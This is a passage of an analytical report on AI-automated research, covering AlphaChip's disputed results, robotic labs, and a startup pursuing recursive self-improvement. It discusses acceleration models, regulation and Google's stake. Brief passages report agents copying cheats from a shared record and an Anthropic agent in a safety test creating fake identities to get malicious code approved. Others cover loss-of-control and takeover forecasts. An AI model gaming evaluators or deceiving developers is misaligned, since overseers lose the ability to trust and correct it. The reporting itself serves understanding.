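A team at the University of California, San Diego, led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng, then rebuilt the parts of AlphaChip that Google had not released. In early 2023 they reported that it didn't consistently beat older methods. Kahng had praised Google's work in a commentary that Nature published with the original paper. Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reports that Nature warned readers in September that the performance claims were in question, and retracted the commentary the next day. In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) drew on both critiques to argue that AlphaChip was worse than human designers, simulated annealing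 and commercial software.

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that the San Diego team had not run their method as described. They said the team had skipped pre-training, stopped training too early and tested the system on older types of chip. The team had also used 26 programs to collect experience, compared with 512 in the Nature paper, and half as many graphics processors. Goldie and colleagues reported that, on one public processor design, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six. They also wrote that Markov had not disclosed co-writing the unpublished Google critique.

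Their evidence that AlphaChip works comes mostly from inside Google. In 2020, engineers ranked layouts for 20 chip blocks without knowing which method had produced each one. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Google later used AlphaChip's layouts for 10 blocks of one AI chip, 15 of another and 25 of a third, Trillium.

Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* includes an endorsement from the chip company MediaTek, which extended the method "in combination with the industry's best practices". This shows real interest from outside Google, but the combination makes it hard to tell how much AlphaChip contributed.

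Nature ended its investigation in 2024, removed the warning and published an addendum with more details of the method. Goldie and colleagues regard this as a complete vindication. The outcome supports them against the accusations of misconduct, but it didn't settle whether other researchers could reproduce the method's performance.

The San Diego team then repeated its tests to answer the objections. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, revised 2025), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues used Google's pre-trained network, added more modern chip technology, ran 256 collecting programs and allowed twice the recommended amount of training. The results for one large processor design, BlackParrot, show why they remained unconvinced. Lower numbers are better in every column.

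| Method | AlphaChip's cost formula | Final wire length | Final power use | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 4.57 W | 21,507 CPU-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 4.51 W | 896 CPU-hours |
| Commercial program | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 4.43 W | 2.6 CPU-hours |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 4.47 W | Not applicable |

The computing times count one graphics processor as ten ordinary processors. AlphaChip did better on some other designs. Annealing got a lower cost than AlphaChip in six of nine comparisons and shorter wires in seven, but AlphaChip had less total signal delay beyond the chip's time limit in six. Human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of six cases on the larger designs.

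The table also shows a problem with the formula itself. The human layout has the worst cost, yet its wires are shorter than those of AlphaChip or annealing. Cheng and colleagues checked this on 30 good layouts of a smaller processor, using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The correlation (τ) between a layout's cost and its final result was 0.40 for wire length, but only 0.05 for the chip's worst signal delay. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.05 means that the layout with the lower cost had the better final result in 52.5% of all pairs of layouts, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

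Goldie and colleagues had pointed out that the correlations in the team's earlier study were weak but positive. The formula may well be good enough to reject terrible layouts. But a long search ends up choosing among good ones, and the formula gives little guidance on which of those are faster. More computing wouldn't help, because the search would only get better at minimising the wrong quantity.

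Patrick Madden, a chip-design researcher and critic of the paper, suggested in Communications of the ACM that Google could run the public benchmarks itself and astonish everyone. Cheng and colleagues reported that the full code and data behind the Nature paper were still unavailable as of November 2025. Several people on both sides have an interest in the outcome. Kahng helped develop RePlAce, the academic program that Google claimed to beat, and Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a chip-design company.

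AlphaChip was probably useful for Google's own chips, where it could learn from many similar blocks. The public tests don't support the broader claim that it is better than older methods. Chip design is about as close to software as physical engineering gets, yet five years after the AlphaChip paper, experts still disagree about whether the method was an advance.

### Laboratories run by robots

Automated laboratories are designed to run experiments on real samples and use the results to choose the next experiment. One of the best known is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. For a 2023 Nature paper, its researchers chose 58 materials that computer calculations predicted to be stable. Models trained on published papers suggested recipes, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the products. If a recipe failed, an algorithm proposed another. The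 researchers reported that the A-Lab made 41 of the 58 in 17 days, and they described those materials as novel.

The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. Atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays in a pattern that depends on their arrangement, and software compared each pattern with the one expected for the target. In 2024 Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues reviewed all the claimed successes and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found the automated analysis unreliable. They thought about two-thirds of the products were probably known materials in which different elements share the same positions at random. The calculations had assumed that each element had its own fixed position, and the two arrangements can produce very similar X-ray patterns.

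Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but defended the main result, that robots could make most of the chosen compounds with little help. Nature has since corrected the paper. The title no longer calls the materials novel, and the number of compounds made is now given as 36 out of 57. The robots were therefore a partial success, but the evaluator wrongly counted some of the A-Lab's results as discoveries.

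The A-Lab was also slow by the standards of machine learning, testing about 350 recipes at roughly 21 a day. Matching the 20,000 runs in five days from the earlier example would take nearly 200 such laboratories.

Later projects have had more convincing results, partly because they measured performance directly. In 2025 MIT researchers described CRESt, a system that combines language models with robots to develop catalysts for fuel cells. Over three months it explored more than 900 chemical mixtures and ran 3,500 tests. The best catalyst combined eight elements and delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. The system also used cameras to look for causes of inconsistent results, such as a slightly misplaced sample, though people still did most of the troubleshooting.

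In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an even larger search. They connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that makes proteins with cell machinery instead of living cells. The model designed the mixtures, and the laboratory tested them and sent back the results. After about 36,000 reactions, the cost of making a standard fluorescent protein was 40% lower than the previous best. The result applied to one protein in one system, and people still had to handle the chemicals and improve some procedures.

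All those reactions took place in only six rounds, an average of 6,000 per round, so the robots, like parallel computer runs, did far more to increase the number of reactions in each round than to make the rounds faster.

Periodic Labs is one of two well-funded companies that want to apply such loops more widely. Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on GNoME at Google DeepMind, launched it in September 2025 with $300 million. One of its goals is to find materials that superconduct, or carry electricity without resistance, at higher temperatures. The founders see their laboratories partly as a source of data that other AI companies lack, including records of failed experiments. That data could fill some of the gaps in what models learn from published papers.

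Lila Sciences, which had raised about $550 million by October 2025, works on both biology and materials. At its public launch in March 2025, it said its AI had designed new antibodies and materials for capturing carbon dioxide, and that its laboratory had produced them in months instead of years. That speedup would be large, but it relies on an estimate of how long ordinary research would have taken. The catalyst and protein results are easier to interpret because they are measured improvements over a specific baseline.

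### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. They think most tests of AI's ability to automate research focus on verifiable tasks, so rapid progress on those tests may reveal little about long, messy projects. Their evidence includes the August evaluation of open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

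In physical science, a task can look easier to verify than it is. The cost of making a protein is easy to check, since the laboratory can measure how much protein it gets and add up the price of the ingredients. It is harder to check whether a laboratory has made a new material, and a program that matches X-ray patterns can do only part of the checking. The A-Lab's researchers needed to know which similar materials already existed, what else could produce the same X-ray pattern and whether their assumptions about the crystal were right.

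A task can also be verifiable, but only slowly. A large clinical trial can show clearly whether a drug prevents heart attacks, but an agent that had to wait five years for each score would learn very little. Researchers then need a faster measurement and have to judge how far to trust it. That judgement is fairly open-ended, as in the argument over AlphaChip's cost formula.

The founders could reply, as Dean does about the Grand Challenges, that a large problem contains subproblems with good measures of success. An automated loop might find a battery electrolyte that conducts better, while people decide whether the finished battery is safe and worth making. This seems the most realistic way to apply the method to physical science, and it could be very valuable even if agents remain poor at open-ended research. Progress on the whole problem would depend on how well people divide it into subproblems.

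Discovery Loop will also have competition when it moves into medicine. pharmaphorum finds it unclear how its approach will differ from that of Nvidia, Amazon, Google's sister company Isomorphic Labs or smaller firms such as Recursion. Recursion has run automated experiments on cells for more than a decade and has a large collection of its own results. Discovery Loop can't reproduce those results in a few days, as it did with a file system and a scheduler, so it will probably need partners with laboratories or several years to build its own.

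## Is AI that improves AI a benefit or a danger?

Physical experiments will probably slow Discovery Loop down when it reaches medicine and materials. Machine learning has fewer such delays, so progress there could be much faster. The New York Times described the company's goal as recursive self-improvement. Some people hope this will greatly speed up science, while others fear that people will lose control of AI.

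### What the company has committed itself to

Discovery Loop describes its aim more mildly, saying on its website that it plans to "rapidly optimize our own technology stack" before moving to other fields. A technology stack is all the hardware and software that a company's products run on, so Discovery Loop could meet that commitment with a faster scheduler, which would be a much smaller undertaking than recursive self-improvement.

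According to DeepTech, Dean told Fei-Fei Li that a system that keeps finding better designs for the model in his MRI-scan example is not strictly recursive, because the system proposing the experiments stays the same. To be recursive, that system would also have to get better at research and use that ability to improve itself again. Li asked whether people meet this standard, giving the example of cooking omelettes, where her first might fail and her tenth be edible. That is ordinary improvement. Dean answered that people also learn how to learn, and that this is the recursive part.

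By that standard, the December post comes closer to describing recursive self-improvement than the website does. The company's loops already cover its own models, and Dean wrote that it can now "automatically improve our systems". If the agents run on the same models they are improving, the loop is recursive in Dean's sense. But they may run on another company's models. Dean hasn't said which models they use or which decisions people will keep making.

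Some other companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" whenever AI helps improve a model, and others only when AI does so with full autonomy, according to *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the loosest definition would cover almost any technology. For example, engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades.

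Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask the narrower question of whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and full automation doesn't guarantee it. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, progress could still slow down at a laboratory with no human researchers.

### The case for building it

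The founders argue that better AI research produces better tools for all the other sciences. Suppose a company wants to find ten new battery materials and can find one a year. If it first spends two years making its search five times as fast, it will have all ten after four years instead of ten. By Amdahl's law, the gain is smaller when physical tests take up most of the time.

Jeff Clune, a researcher at Recursive Superintelligence, gives two other reasons. He argues in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that people will inevitably build self-improving AI, so the best course is to help make it safe. He also thinks automated research can improve safety. His past work includes Rainbow Teaming, which searches for many different prompts that make a model misbehave, so developers can find its weaknesses before users do.

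The argument from safety research is stronger than the argument from inevitability. Discovery Loop could run a loop that looks for failures in its own agents, and a thousand parallel attempts would probably find some that a person would miss. But the loop would find only failures that its evaluator could recognise. The argument from inevitability could justify almost any project, and it doesn't explain why a careful company should help the technology arrive sooner.

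### The fear of losing control

Others expect the same speed but see it as a danger. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, told the Associated Press that AI research will accelerate as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. He called fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, published the day after Discovery Loop's launch, describes the worry that AI could change civilisation faster than people can understand or control.

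Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, has made some of the most alarming forecasts. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, an AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He puts the chance of disaster at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can. He wants to pause algorithmic progress at the frontier until security and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) have caught up. Algorithmic progress is the kind of work Discovery Loop has started with.

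A much smaller speedup could still overwhelm the people checking the work. The company ran about 42 loops a day between its launch and December 2, so its 43 people could in principle have looked at every outcome. In the earlier example, with 1,000 experiments in each six-hour round, each person would have to check 93 results a day. At five minutes each, that would take almost eight hours.

Errors could also do more damage in a recursive loop. If an agent wrongly accepts a change to the model that runs the agents, they may become worse at judging every later change, whereas a bad change to the MRI model would only make that model worse. Vaid's experiments, in which agents copied cheats from a shared record, give this concern some experimental support.

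Other researchers expect more gradual change. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. He said attempts to have AI train and improve new AI systems had produced minor gains but no big creative leaps. Aguirre thinks those leaps are now much closer. Dean expects automation to speed up research, but he told Li that the speedup would have limits.

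### A model of the feedback

Researchers often summarise the disagreement with a single number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when a company doubles its total research effort to date. Software efficiency is how much a company can get an AI system to do with a given amount of compute. Doubling the total effort makes software about 2.3 times as efficient if r is 1.2, but only about 1.6 times as efficient if r is 0.7.

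Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research per day. But the next doubling also needs more research than the last one, by a factor of 2^(1/r), because the easiest ideas have gone. Each doubling time is therefore the last one multiplied by

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the extra research more than makes up for the harder ideas, and slows down if r is below 1. The table shows how long each doubling takes if the first takes six months.

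| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling | Total for six doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 4.2 months | 27.5 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 36 months |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 10.9 months | 14.6 months | 86 months |

At r = 1.2, the doubling time halves after every six doublings. If this continued forever, the doubling times would add up to only 55 months, and software would then be infinitely efficient. Since that is impossible, r must eventually fall, and the important question is how much efficiency will have increased by then.

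The starting speed matters too. At r = 1.2, a millionfold improvement takes 20 doublings, or about 50 months if the first takes six. If full automation made research eight times as fast from the start, the same improvement would take about six months.

### How large r might be

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from past progress in AI software that the feedback from AI improving AI could overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Davidson and Tom Houlden used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, in a later Forethought paper, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* That range allows for both a rapid slowdown and an extremely fast acceleration.

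Davidson and Houlden nevertheless forecast that once AI fully automated AI research, software improvements alone would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years. They cite an estimate that a millionfold improvement could take a company from 30,000 AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million thinking 120 times as fast. On the Effective Altruism Forum, they call their model extremely basic and say they don't have much faith in its specific numbers.

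In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues measured AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the productivity gain had been about 9% per point.

The 9% is about 0.6 of the 15% needed, and this ratio works much like r. With r at 0.6, a doubling that took six months would be followed by one that took about nine and a half months. On these numbers, feedback alone would not keep progress accelerating. But Cunningham and colleagues found that the return had been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

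The 9% is also one of the least certain numbers in the calculation. It comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and METR's 2025 trial showed how wrong developers can be about their own speed. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish better evidence, including how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Discovery Loop could publish some of this without revealing its methods.

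METR found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. This does not settle the matter either, because the speedup includes the effect of more compute, whereas r concerns what would happen if compute stayed the same.

### The effect of fixed compute

Most of the evidence on r comes from years when researchers had more and more compute. If the number of AI researchers grows much faster than the number of chips, they may have to wait for each other's experiments to finish.

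Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the speed of software progress as

θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

A is software efficiency, K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, including work by AI. F combines compute and labour into one measure of research effort. The exponent φ describes whether progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find, λ accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work at the same time, and θ sets the overall speed.

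The answer depends heavily on F. If AI researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, for example by choosing better experiments, then r is λ/(1 − φ). Ege Erdil and colleagues studied this case in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu describe their evidence on whether r exceeds 1 as mixed. In an intermediate case, where each 1% increase in compute raises research effort by γ%, fixed compute reduces r to

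(1 − γ) × λ/(1 − φ).

If γ is 0.4, an r of 1.2 falls to 0.72, which turns acceleration into a slowdown like the one in the table's last row.

If compute and labour are hard to substitute for each other, the limit is much stricter. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, one input can replace the other fairly easily, and when it is below 1, it can't. Suppose compute and labour start out equally important, and a company gets 1,000 times as much labour with no extra compute. Its research effort grows 266-fold if σ is 2 and 32-fold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, it only doubles, even with an infinite number of AI researchers.

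Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, so they looked at how far the companies shifted towards compute. Their first estimate was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. Their second, which counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace those experiments at all.

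The estimates differ so much because an hour of compute became cheaper while a full-size experiment became more expensive. The study also has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and it takes the ratio of research to training compute for all four companies from a single press report about OpenAI's spending. So it shows clearly what the disagreement depends on, but it can't resolve it.

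Which estimate is more relevant to Discovery Loop depends mainly on how well small experiments predict what will happen in large models. If they predict it well, thousands of cheap runs can replace a few expensive ones, and the higher estimate is more relevant. If the company has to confirm every important result at full size, the lower estimate is more relevant. Better agents could also improve these predictions, which would reduce the number of large runs the company needs.

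Eth and Davidson considered two such limits, the cost of experiments and the months it takes to train a model from scratch, and thought there might be ways around both. For example, a developer could keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Cunningham and colleagues add that compute may not stay fixed, because a company whose AI earns money can buy more chips. Discovery Loop has $1.2 billion to spend before it earns anything, though most of its rivals can buy more chips too.

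People could be another bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as many tasks that all have to be done, some of which only people can do so far. Progress depends partly on how quickly AI takes over those tasks, and making AI cheaper to run doesn't guarantee that it can do them. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so a favourable result wouldn't answer Whitfill and Wu's objection.

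### Patel and Erdil in November 2026

Until a few months ago, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects automated research to then produce AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

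Patel changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. Within three years, models went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI is still much better at solving well-defined problems than at inventing new fields of mathematics. But Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, because companies mainly want methods that work, even without an elegant theory of why. A system that keeps combining known ideas could therefore make a lot of progress.

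This is close to the founders' case for starting with machine learning, and it has the same weak point. Cindy Wu replied to Patel on X that someone first has to define a metric that agents can't exploit, and that this is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that real advances usually show up in many measures at once. The transformer, for example, was invented for translation but turned out to be good at generating images too.

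Using several measures makes cheating harder, since a trick that exploits one test will often fail on another. But a measure of general ability can still miss important properties, such as whether a model reports its failures honestly. Patel's answer is more convincing on whether agents can make models more capable than on whether they can keep them safe.

Patel also described a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can work on without being experts in other subjects. If that is right, Discovery Loop may gain more from loops that improve its training data than from new versions of the architecture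 search that inspired the company.

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced that the feedback will be strong enough. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI will make explosive progress within three years with a fixed amount of compute. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, put the chance of an explosion above 50%. He thought AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027.

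Erdil still expects rapid progress. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He and Kokotajlo also agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that even the lower one was high enough to justify a serious plan. That seems right. If an engineer gave a bridge a 10% chance of collapsing within three years, the city would close it without waiting for a more precise estimate.

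### The proposed ban

Some politicians want to stop research on AI that improves AI. In September 2026, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress.

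Reason objects in its headline that the broader bill would outlaw systems people already use. A ban on recursive self-improvement could do the same, depending on how it defined the term. If it covered any AI that helps build better AI, it would prohibit the coding agents that nearly every AI developer uses. It would also have prohibited using AlphaEvolve to cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

If the ban applied only when AI did all the work, Discovery Loop could keep a few people in charge of general goals and carry on almost unchanged. A better rule might use Dean's own distinction, which depends on whether a system improves the model that directs its research. The company could then still automate work on MRI models or batteries, but not on the models behind its own agents.

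Enforcement would be difficult even with a good definition. From the outside, a model that rewrites its own training code looks much like a model that fixes bugs in an app. METR's staff needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up its research. Regulators would probably need similar access and records of which models and how much compute each project used.

A national ban could also move the research to other countries. Erdil and Kokotajlo both think the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty. But Erdil considers it too early to pause, while Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control of AI unless companies slow down substantially. In mid-September, several AI industry leaders also joined a call to slow down, according to Fortune.

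### Whether existing laws apply

Two states have passed laws regulating the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Their main requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Discovery Loop has announced no revenue, and the $1.2 billion it raised from investors doesn't count as revenue. California's law also counts the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control a developer or are under the same control. Google's revenue would count if Google controlled Discovery Loop, but a minority stake doesn't normally give an investor control.

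SB 53 also has lighter duties for smaller developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish some information when they release such a model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. But the civil penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large developers.

Even these lighter duties might not apply to Discovery Loop for some time. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the 8,000 chips in the earlier example would have to train a single model for almost exactly a year to reach 10²⁶ operations. A six-hour run on eight chips uses about 7 × 10¹⁹, roughly 1.4 million times fewer. The company could run thousands of such experiments and discover a much better training method without coming under the law.

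These thresholds make sense if the danger comes mainly from large models that millions of people use. They are a poor fit for a small company whose most important product may be a method. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, used a threshold of $100 million in compute spent on training frontier models. A spending threshold like that would be more likely to cover a well-funded start-up, but only if it also counted smaller experiments.

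### What the founders have said about safety

Neither the August website nor Dean's December post sets out a safety policy. On December 2, the site's menu had sections on the company's approach, mission, team, blog and jobs, but none on safety. The closest thing to a commitment is the stated goal of building AI that acts as a "deeply positive, empowering force for humanity". This describes the result the founders want, but not what they would do if an experiment went wrong.

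In a February 2025 interview with Patel, *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*, Dean placed himself between people who expect AI to overwhelm humanity and people who expect everything to be fine. He described keeping AI under control as an engineering problem and compared it to developing aircraft software, which has a good safety record despite the danger. He also co-wrote *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), a paper that argues for actively steering AI towards the public good. John Hennessy, another co-author, is now an investor in Discovery Loop.

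The aircraft comparison is useful, but it sets a high standard. Aircraft makers must test software against detailed requirements, record every change and satisfy an outside regulator before anyone flies. Discovery Loop's version control system could provide the record of changes, but the company has no publicly known equivalent of the regulator, and it takes pride in how quickly it changes its systems.

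Dean's doubt about limitless acceleration is a reasonable reply to the most extreme forecasts. But people would struggle to keep up with the 93 results per person per day in the example, and ordinary computers can already reach that speed. Dean also told Li that people still have to decide what they want to accomplish together, which leaves open how they would enforce that decision on thousands of agents.

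Two of the seed investors, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, also disagree about the danger. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, and has since estimated a 10–20% chance that it will take control from people. LeCun has long dismissed such fears as exaggerated.

A short but useful policy could list the changes that need a person's approval, starting with changes to the models that run the agents and to the evaluators that score them. It could also limit what agents can reach outside the company's machines. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute revealed that an Anthropic agent had created fake identities during a test and tried to get a real developer to approve malicious code, Axios reported. The test was unusually permissive and caused no known harm, but Discovery Loop's agents also write code and submit it for approval.

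## Whom the company answers to: Google's stake and the public benefit charter

Discovery Loop has published no safety policy, so it relies on the judgement of the people who run it. Google may have some influence over them because it is an investor and supplies the company's compute. As a public benefit corporation, the company also has legal duties beyond profit, but only shareholders can enforce them in court.

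### The deal with Google

Google will invest in Discovery Loop and will supply compute for at least the first year. In the August memos from Pichai and Hassabis, Pichai wrote that the two companies would also collaborate on a research framework for machine learning systems and infrastructure.

Neither company has disclosed how much Alphabet invested, what percentage it owns, or whether its shares carry votes or a board seat. Dean listed Alphabet last of the six firms in the seed round and gave no individual amounts. If Discovery Loop was worth $11.2 billion after the round, as in the earlier example, $100 million would have bought 0.9% of it and $500 million would have bought 4.5%.

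A large stake doesn't always bring control. Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seat, according to court documents that The New York Times obtained in 2025.

It is also unclear who pays for Discovery Loop's compute. Dominguez (2026), in *Google just funded the startup its 4 best people left to build*, first writes that Alphabet is paying for it and later that Google is renting the company the machines. If Google gives the compute away, that amounts to a second investment. If Google charges for it, Alphabet could get much of its money back. At about $140 million a year for 8,000 chips, as in the earlier example, Discovery Loop would pay Google $100 million in less than nine months. Only part of this would be profit, because Google would have to pay for the chips and electricity.

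Google could gain some leverage when the first year ends. It could raise its prices or, if its newest chips were scarce, keep them for Gemini. Discovery Loop could then move to another cloud provider. The founders wrote their own scheduler and file system, so they would have less to rebuild than a company that relied on Google's software. But if they use Google's AI chips, they would probably have to rework some of their code to run well on Nvidia's.

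Neither company has disclosed who owns the discoveries, which may be the most important term of their agreement. Suppose an agent makes a training program 10% faster during the joint research with Google. Google trains much larger models, so the improvement could be worth far more to Google than to a company of 43 people. Under the agreement, Google might be able to use it for free or might have to pay Discovery Loop. Discovery Loop is starting with machine learning, so this term could decide whether its first valuable results bring in any money. Google also generally owns what its employees invent at work, and neither company has said which of those inventions the founders may keep using.

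### The loss to Google

Many people saw the departures as a serious loss for Google. Cai's Reuters story, *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, quotes Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management, who expected the loss of the four to "leave a mark for some time". Axios reported that Rohan Anil, a former Google engineer who co-founded another AI company, wrote on X that it was "so over" for Google. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes Steven Levy, who compared Dean and Ghemawat's departure to Mick Jagger and Keith Richards leaving the Rolling Stones to start a new band.

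Alphabet's shares fell about 4% that day. Reports of a 5% fall probably come from the middle of the day, when the shares were down as much as 5.4%, according to *Alphabet shares fall 5% as AI pioneer Jeff Dean exits* (2026). The shares fell more than 1% further on Thursday, 鲍 (Bao) reports.

In June, Alphabet's shares had fallen about 5% in a day after Shazeer and Jumper announced that they were leaving. IBTimes UK's *Google Loses Top AI Talent to Rivals* puts that loss at $264 billion, which implies that Alphabet was worth about $5 trillion afterwards. If it was worth about the same in early August, the 4% fall came to roughly $200 billion, or 20 times Discovery Loop's reported valuation of $10 billion.

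The four founders' exit may not account for all of the $200 billion fall. Investors also learned that day that Hassabis was giving up the daily management of Google DeepMind, and they already knew that Google's latest model was late. Kavout's *Alphabet's 4% Drop Masks AI Momentum Amidst Strategic Leadership Shift* quotes Barton Crockett, an analyst at Rosenblatt, calling the sell-off "a bit of a nervous reaction". But if the founders' exit caused even a twentieth of the fall, it cost Alphabet's shareholders as much as Discovery Loop was reportedly worth.

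Delays to Gemini made the timing worse. In May Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it in June. It missed that deadline and another in mid-July, and the model was still unreleased in August. Nolan counts three missed deadlines in all. Three DeepMind engineers told her that Google had not prioritized coding enough, and a Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve in that area.

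Dean and Vinyals were co-leading Gemini in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 and, in the view of much of the industry, closed the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic. They were still co-leading it when the next model slipped. A source told Cai that senior managers in Google's cloud division were pleased that Kavukcuoglu was taking over, because they expected him to do more to turn Gemini into products.

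Google has since released Gemini 4, one of the strongest public models. It had started training the model before the founders left, so the release is only weak evidence about how well Google can do without them.

The four were also part of a longer trend. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where researchers and engineers work. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. Anthropic hired 22 for each departure in 2025, and OpenAI hired 5.7.

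Google DeepMind was therefore still growing, though much more slowly than before. Zeki compiled public information in August, about halfway through the third quarter, so the latest ratio could change. The ratio also counts Jeff Dean the same as a new graduate, so it understates the loss when unusually senior people leave.

### A share in work that Google couldn't keep

Google's investment looks more sensible if the founders were going to leave anyway. According to Small, Pichai had tried to talk them into staying, so the investment was Google's second choice. Nobody has reported what Pichai offered them.

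Google had few ways to stop them. Dominguez points out that California doesn't enforce contracts that ban employees from joining or starting a competitor. Google could try to outbid the investors, but the founders wanted their own company, and money doesn't always keep people for long. Cai recalls that Google paid billions of dollars to hire Shazeer and his team from his start-up, and he left for OpenAI less than two years later. A stake in Discovery Loop is valuable to Google even if none of the founders comes back.

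Dominguez argues that Alphabet "bought a seat next to the fastest compounding process anyone has attempted". There's no good evidence yet that Discovery Loop's process is the fastest, but the argument doesn't depend on that, because Google would want to be close to automated research if it had even a modest chance of working very well.

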